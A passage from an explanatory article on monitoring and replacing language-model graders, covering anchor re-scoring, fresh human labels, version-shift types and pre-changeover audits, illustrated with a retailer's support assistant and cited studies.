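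Li does not split the anchors by topic. Suppose the retailer's grader becomes stricter only about refunds, which make up a tenth of the anchors. If scores on those replies fall by 0.3, the anchor average falls by only 0.03, so the grader alarm may take a very long time to go off. The system alarm tracks refunds separately, so it registers the full 0.3. The verdict would probably be "system", and the retailer would look for a fault in an assistant that hadn't changed. Li mentions the reduced sensitivity but didn't test a grader change confined to one topic.

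### When both change, or neither does

If the system and the grader change together, the rule gives the verdict "grader". Li chose this deliberately, because a changed grader's evidence against the system is no longer reliable. On HelpSteer2, the verdict for the stricter prompt was correct in 110 of 120 runs, but in 53 of those the system had also got worse. An on-call team that took the verdict to mean the assistant was fine would have missed the decline in all 53.

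The rule also has no time limit when the grader alarm comes first. If the grader alarm goes off in March and nobody resets the monitor, a system alarm in June still produces the verdict "grader".

When the fixed items indicate that the grader changed, the retailer can check whether the assistant changed too by having the new grader score old and new replies together. Suppose the old grader passed 82% of replies during the baseline period, and the new one passes 74% of this week's. If the new grader passes 77% of the stored baseline replies, its greater strictness accounts for about five of the eight points. The other three come from the assistant or from a change in the questions. This check works only if the retailer has kept a random sample of the assistant's old replies.

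Anchor scores don't reveal an error that the grader has made from the start. If it has always wrongly accepted a 30-day return period, its scores on the relevant anchors stay too high by the same amount. The gap between those scores and the human labels doesn't change, so the verdict is "none" even if the assistant starts making that mistake more often. The labels can still help find such errors if someone reads the anchors with the largest gaps before monitoring begins.

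Anchors also don't detect the problem that Kleinkop and colleagues studied, in which an unchanged grader becomes less accurate because the conversations change. In one of their tests, the typical error of a GPT-5.4-nano grader on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 0.37 to 0.66 right after the shift. Anchors from before the shift would have shown no change. If the grader was too harsh on the new conversations, Li's rule would probably have given the verdict "system".

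People's standards can change too. Li warns that this makes the grader alarm harder to interpret, but the alarm probably won't go off, because an unchanged grader gives the old replies the same scores. The problem appears when the retailer updates its rubric to match what customers now want. The anchor scores change and the grader alarm correctly goes off, but the old labels make it look as if the grader has moved away from people's standards. The retailer then has to relabel the anchors.

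All of this evidence for the full method comes from one single-author preprint that used graders from one vendor. The mathematical guarantee against false grader alarms doesn't depend on the vendor, but the delays and detection rates might. Sunkavalli's results with models from four providers support re-scoring fixed items, but they don't test the two-alarm rule.

### Fresh labels every week

Netflix checks its grader against new human-labelled items instead of frozen ones. One language model writes short explanations of why Netflix recommends a film or series, and another grades them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which at least three people rated each of about 300 recent explanations every week. The sample included explanations that the grader had passed at once, passed after revision or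 rejected, with extra weight on new titles.

The human raters also set the standard for the grader. Kong and colleagues compare each rater, and the grader, with the majority label, and require the grader to score no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters correctly reject 94%, 90% and 86% of the bad explanations, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the grader must reject at least 82%. In a week with harder items, the raters disagree more and the limit drops. But a standard deviation based on three people is very rough. Scores of 91%, 90% and 89% would have put the limit at 88%.

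Kong and colleagues apply the same test separately to new titles, where they expect the grader to fail first. The grader stayed within the limit in every week of a five-week experiment, so their system for retuning it never had to run. This result reflects well on the grader, but it doesn't show that the method would catch one that had drifted.

The weekly reading also revealed problems that the agreement figures missed. Some explanations met every criterion but still sounded odd. Comparisons between stand-up specials could be misleading because two shows with the same labels may come from very different cultures. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writers change the guidelines for people and retune the grader to match.

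Fresh labels can also separate cases that look identical on the live chart. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has got worse. A stricter grader would cause the same fall. With anchors and fresh labels together, the retailer could distinguish these cases:

| Live score | Anchor scores | People's ratings of new replies | Likely explanation |
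|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Level | Fall | The assistant is worse, or the questions are harder |
| Falls | Level | Level | The grader is too strict on a new kind of conversation |
| Falls | Fall | Level | The grader has become stricter |
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The grader has changed, and the assistant may be worse too |
| Level | Level | Fall | The grader misses the new errors, or people have become stricter |

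Labelling new replies takes far more human ratings than labelling anchors. Three ratings for each of 300 new replies is 900 ratings a week, or about 47,000 a year, while three ratings for each of 200 anchors is only 600 until their labels go out of date. The retailer could re-score its anchors every day and have people rate a smaller sample of new replies, increasing the sample after an alarm or a product launch.

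## What happens to scores when the grader is replaced

The retailer can detect an unannounced change to its grader by re-scoring fixed items. Sometimes the retailer changes the grader itself, because the provider is retiring the old model or a newer one looks better. It then knows the date of the change, but still has to decide whether the new grader is fit to use and how to compare the new scores with the old ones.

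*OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper about software that lets a language model work through long tasks, reports two scores for the same test run. The grader that had scored the run in March was no longer available, so its successor scored the same work again, and the result fell from 80.39% to 77.27%.

A newer grader may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of the Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series as graders. Accuracy clearly improved in only two of 18 tests, both comparing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. When the task was to pick the better of two replies, no new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. Even equally accurate graders aren't interchangeable, because if each is right about 80 of 100 replies, they can still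 give different verdicts on as many as 40.

### Three changes with the same average

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang distinguish a moved origin, a changed order and a loss of resolution. Suppose a grader has scored five research proposals, and three possible successors score them again (the numbers are invented):

| Proposal | Old grader | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
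|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

All three successors raise the average by one point, so a chart of averages would show the same jump each time. The right response is different in each case:

- **Moved origin:** every score has risen by one and the ranking is the same. The team can recalibrate by subtracting one.
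- **Changed order:** the best two proposals were E and D, and now they are B and D. Subtracting one corrects the average but leaves B on top. To compare old proposals with new ones, the team has to have the new grader rescore the old ones.
- **Lost resolution:** the scores no longer contain any differences between proposals, and no adjustment can restore them. The team should withhold the new grader.

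A pass rate has the same weakness. The retailer's old and new graders could both pass 82% of replies while failing different ones.

Zhang and Yang describe the three changes with one formula:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Suppose a grader's score is *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *z* is a list of the grader's judgments of a proposal's soundness, novelty and so on, *w* is the weight on each judgment, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a score. Changing *b* shifts every total by the same amount. If *g* becomes almost flat, proposals with different totals get nearly the same score.

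Changing how much each criterion counts can change how proposals rank. Suppose a grader rates one proposal 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, the first scores 6.8 and the second 5.9. With the weights reversed, they score 5.2 and 7.1. Nobody can observe the ratings on each criterion or the weights directly, so one can tell from the scores which kind of change has happened, but not which criterion now counts for more.

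### Three graders and their successors

The study used 348 proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, along with the human reviewers' ratings. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The graders were open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Zhang and Yang recorded the exact revision of each model's weights, so no provider could change a grader during the study. They also preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, main questions and analysis code for each stage before collecting that stage's scores.

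The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. For Qwen, a third of a standard deviation is roughly half a point.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Top-30% selection that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 26% | 39% |
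| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Qwen comes closest to a constant shift, with scores moving by about the same amount on the anchors as on the wider pool. But the shift varied between proposals. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, fitted to the whole pool, removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap between the two versions. The team could therefore correct Qwen's average but not its individual scores.

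Gemma's average shift on the wider pool is small enough to be due to chance, but only because larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third.

The new Gemma is probably also the better grader. Its scores for sound and flawed anchors were 3.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.0 for the old version, and its scores on the pool followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five models' scores did. A team could reasonably want to adopt it, but shouldn't plot its scores on the same line as the old version's.

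### Specific comments and identical scores

The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. Zhang and Yang checked whether a fault in their software had caused this and found that all 252 replies they examined were in the right format. The comments accompanying the scores were specific to each proposal and shared very little wording. When the researchers asked only for a list of defects, the new version listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for sound ones, whereas the old version had listed more for the sound ones. The new Mistral could evidently find differences between proposals, but its scores didn't reflect them.

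Someone who read a few of its comments would therefore have found nothing wrong. Changing the temperature made no real difference either. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, but they still varied much less than the old version's. On 48 pieces of code, the new Mistral used a normal range of scores, though it was much more lenient than the old one. A grader that works on one task can fail on another, so the retailer has to test a new grader on its own conversations with its own prompt.

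The table shows that 59% of the selection changed when the new Mistral replaced the old one. Picking 30% of the proposals at random would change about 70% of the old selection on average, so the new version matched it only slightly better than chance. But the old version was already unreliable, and running it twice changed 38% of its selection. After subtracting the average change between two runs of the same version, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 points to the replacement. Their figures for that comparison imply a total change of only about 34%, rather than 59%, perhaps because many scores are tied and the selection depends on how the software breaks ties. By the same measure, the replacement accounts for 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, whose ranking changed the most.

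Moving to a different developer's grader was usually more disruptive. Across 12 such pairs, between 40% and 77% of the top-30% selection changed.

### Giving both versions the same facts

Two versions of a grader might score a proposal differently because one has more information about its subject. If so, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract facts from each proposal, such as which datasets it planned to use, and added them to both graders' prompts. They also tried a placebo, a list of general statements about the field that contained no information about the proposal.

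| Added to the prompt | Gap between Qwen versions | Gap between Gemma versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| General statements | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed little of the gap, and the irrelevant statements closed more. Adding any list of statements seems to change how these models score. Without the irrelevant statements as a placebo, the small improvement for Qwen could have looked like evidence that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

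The test is very limited because the facts touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. It shows that neutral background facts don't make two versions agree, but an expert's notes on what matters in each proposal still might. Lists of actual defects, which covered 29% of the weaknesses, seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. So the retailer can't assume that two graders with the same refund policy will give comparable scores.

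### An audit before the changeover

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls on anchors from the team's own field. It asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new grader still tell items apart? If more than half of its scores are the same, or if sound anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations above flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it.
2. Has the ranking changed? If the old and new rankings agree less than two runs of either version do, the team should rescore old items or keep the old grader.
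3. Have decisions changed? If the two versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, the team should recalibrate.

The order of the questions matters because recalibration can't repair a grader that fails the first or restore a ranking that fails the second. The first question needs both of its tests, as Mistral's results show. Its gap between sound and flawed anchors was 0.24, so close to the limit that it would have passed about half the time with a slightly different set of anchors. It clearly failed the other test, because 93% of its scores were identical, far over the limit.

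The researchers chose these limits by convention and wrote them down formally only after seeing some of the results, so the audit's success on the three original pairs is weak evidence that it works. They then kept the limits fixed and tried two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and they disagreed on 12.5% of decisions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash, and they disagreed on 16.7%. In both cases the audit found no loss of resolution and recommended recalibration.

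In a larger test of the GPT pair, on 220 other proposals, the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibrating with a conversion fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. The shift was 0.73 on these proposals, compared with 0.45 on the anchors, so the anchors had given too low an estimate. With Gemma, they had given too high an estimate. The retailer should therefore use anchors to identify the kind of change, and a random sample of ordinary replies to measure its size.

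However, the tests on the new pairs applied only the limits in the first and third questions. On the anchors, the rank correlation between the two GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for two runs of the same version. The ranking had therefore changed by the standard of the audit's second question, so the team should have rescored old items or kept the old grader. Qwen fails that question too, although the paper treats it mainly as a case of a moved origin. The limit is probably too strict, because almost any new model will rank a few items differently. A team would do better to decide beforehand how much reordering it can tolerate.

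### An audit of essay graders

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit approached the same problem with methods that exam boards use for human markers. In its main test, 12 models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons between older and newer models gave these results:

| Replacement | Change in average score |
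|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and the largest was 13% of the scale. Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much stricter with the next, so a provider's last update is a poor guide to its next one. Across the two studies, five of the ten replacements made the grader more lenient, four made it stricter, and the direction of Gemma's change is unclear. These results don't support the common belief that newer graders are harsher.

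Correlation with human scores wouldn't have revealed the largest change, a fall of 133 points when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The correlation was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, because a shift that affects every essay equally doesn't change it. A team that chose its grader by correlation alone would have seen a tiny improvement and had no warning of the fall.

The 20-essay monitor described earlier usually detected all of these shifts except the one for Opus. The difference between two versions' scores on a single essay has a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points. A shift of 133 points is therefore easy to detect, but one of 19 is not. This kind of monitor tracks only the average, so it could easily miss a replacement like Gemma's.

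Sunkavalli also lost access to one of the graders, Sonnet 4, when the provider closed it to accounts like the one in the study. Sonnet 4 had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, so the study has no English scores from it. The closure was discovered when every request failed in a routine check with 12 fixed essays. Anyone who loses access this way can no longer run the old and new versions side by side. All the models ran on one Amazon platform, so some of the measured changes may come from the serving software instead of the weights.

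After seeing the main results, Sunkavalli tested whether recalibration could correct the shift in scores when the grader changes. Without it, a group of essays scored first by Sonnet 4.5 and then by Sonnet 4.6 would appear to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, though a single calibration was typically off by about seven points.

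Calibrated scores can be accurate enough for a chart of averages but not accurate enough individually to decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After calibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of them. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors too.

### Changing graders without breaking the chart

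Together, the two studies suggest that the retailer run both graders for a while, rescore old replies with the new grader, and then start a new baseline.

The overlap has to begin while the old grader is still available. Suppose the two graders disagree on 13% of replies and the new one's pass rate is five points lower. After one night of 500 conversations, the retailer knows that gap to within about three points, and after two weeks, to within one. Both studies compared versions on identical items, as an overlap does, but they used stored texts rather than live traffic.

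During the overlap, the retailer should also have the old grader score the anchors twice, because answering the audit's second question requires knowing how much the rankings vary between runs. The second set of scores also helps prevent the false alarms that the choice of anchors can cause. Donoghue and Sgammato kept such alarms rare in simulations by comparing the new scores with a second set from the original period, separately for each original score.

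Some of the evidence for rescoring comes from human markers. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) compared ways of linking scores from two sittings of a licensing test for educators. Assuming that the markers' standards had stayed the same produced a large error. Having one new marker rescore about 500 old sets of answers gave nearly the same result as using two. The study used the two-marker result as its benchmark, so it can't show how accurate that result was.

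If the grader is a language model, the retailer can afford to rescore all its recent conversations. Three months of conversations require about 45,000 verdicts, which would cost roughly $70 at the price Li assumed, though long conversations would cost more. Rescoring is safer than adding a fixed correction to the old scores, because the correction needed can change with the mix of conversations. Suppose the new grader's pass rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than the old one's on easy conversations and 10 points lower on hard ones. When 80% of conversations are easy, the two graders' overall pass rates are identical, so the correction is zero. When the faulty kettles reduce the easy share to 60%, the new grader's overall pass rate is 2.5 points lower than the old one's would have been, so part of the decline on the chart comes from the change of grader.

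Neither study tested the last step, starting a new baseline, in a running monitor. But every alarm compares new scores with old ones, so an alarm that keeps the old grader's baseline may go off because the grader changed, or miss a real decline. The retailer needs to reset the alarms on both live and anchor scores and mark the date on the chart. It can calculate the new baseline immediately from the rescored history. If it has to collect fresh scores instead, it should postpone updates to the assistant until it has enough scores, or the baseline will mix two versions of the assistant.
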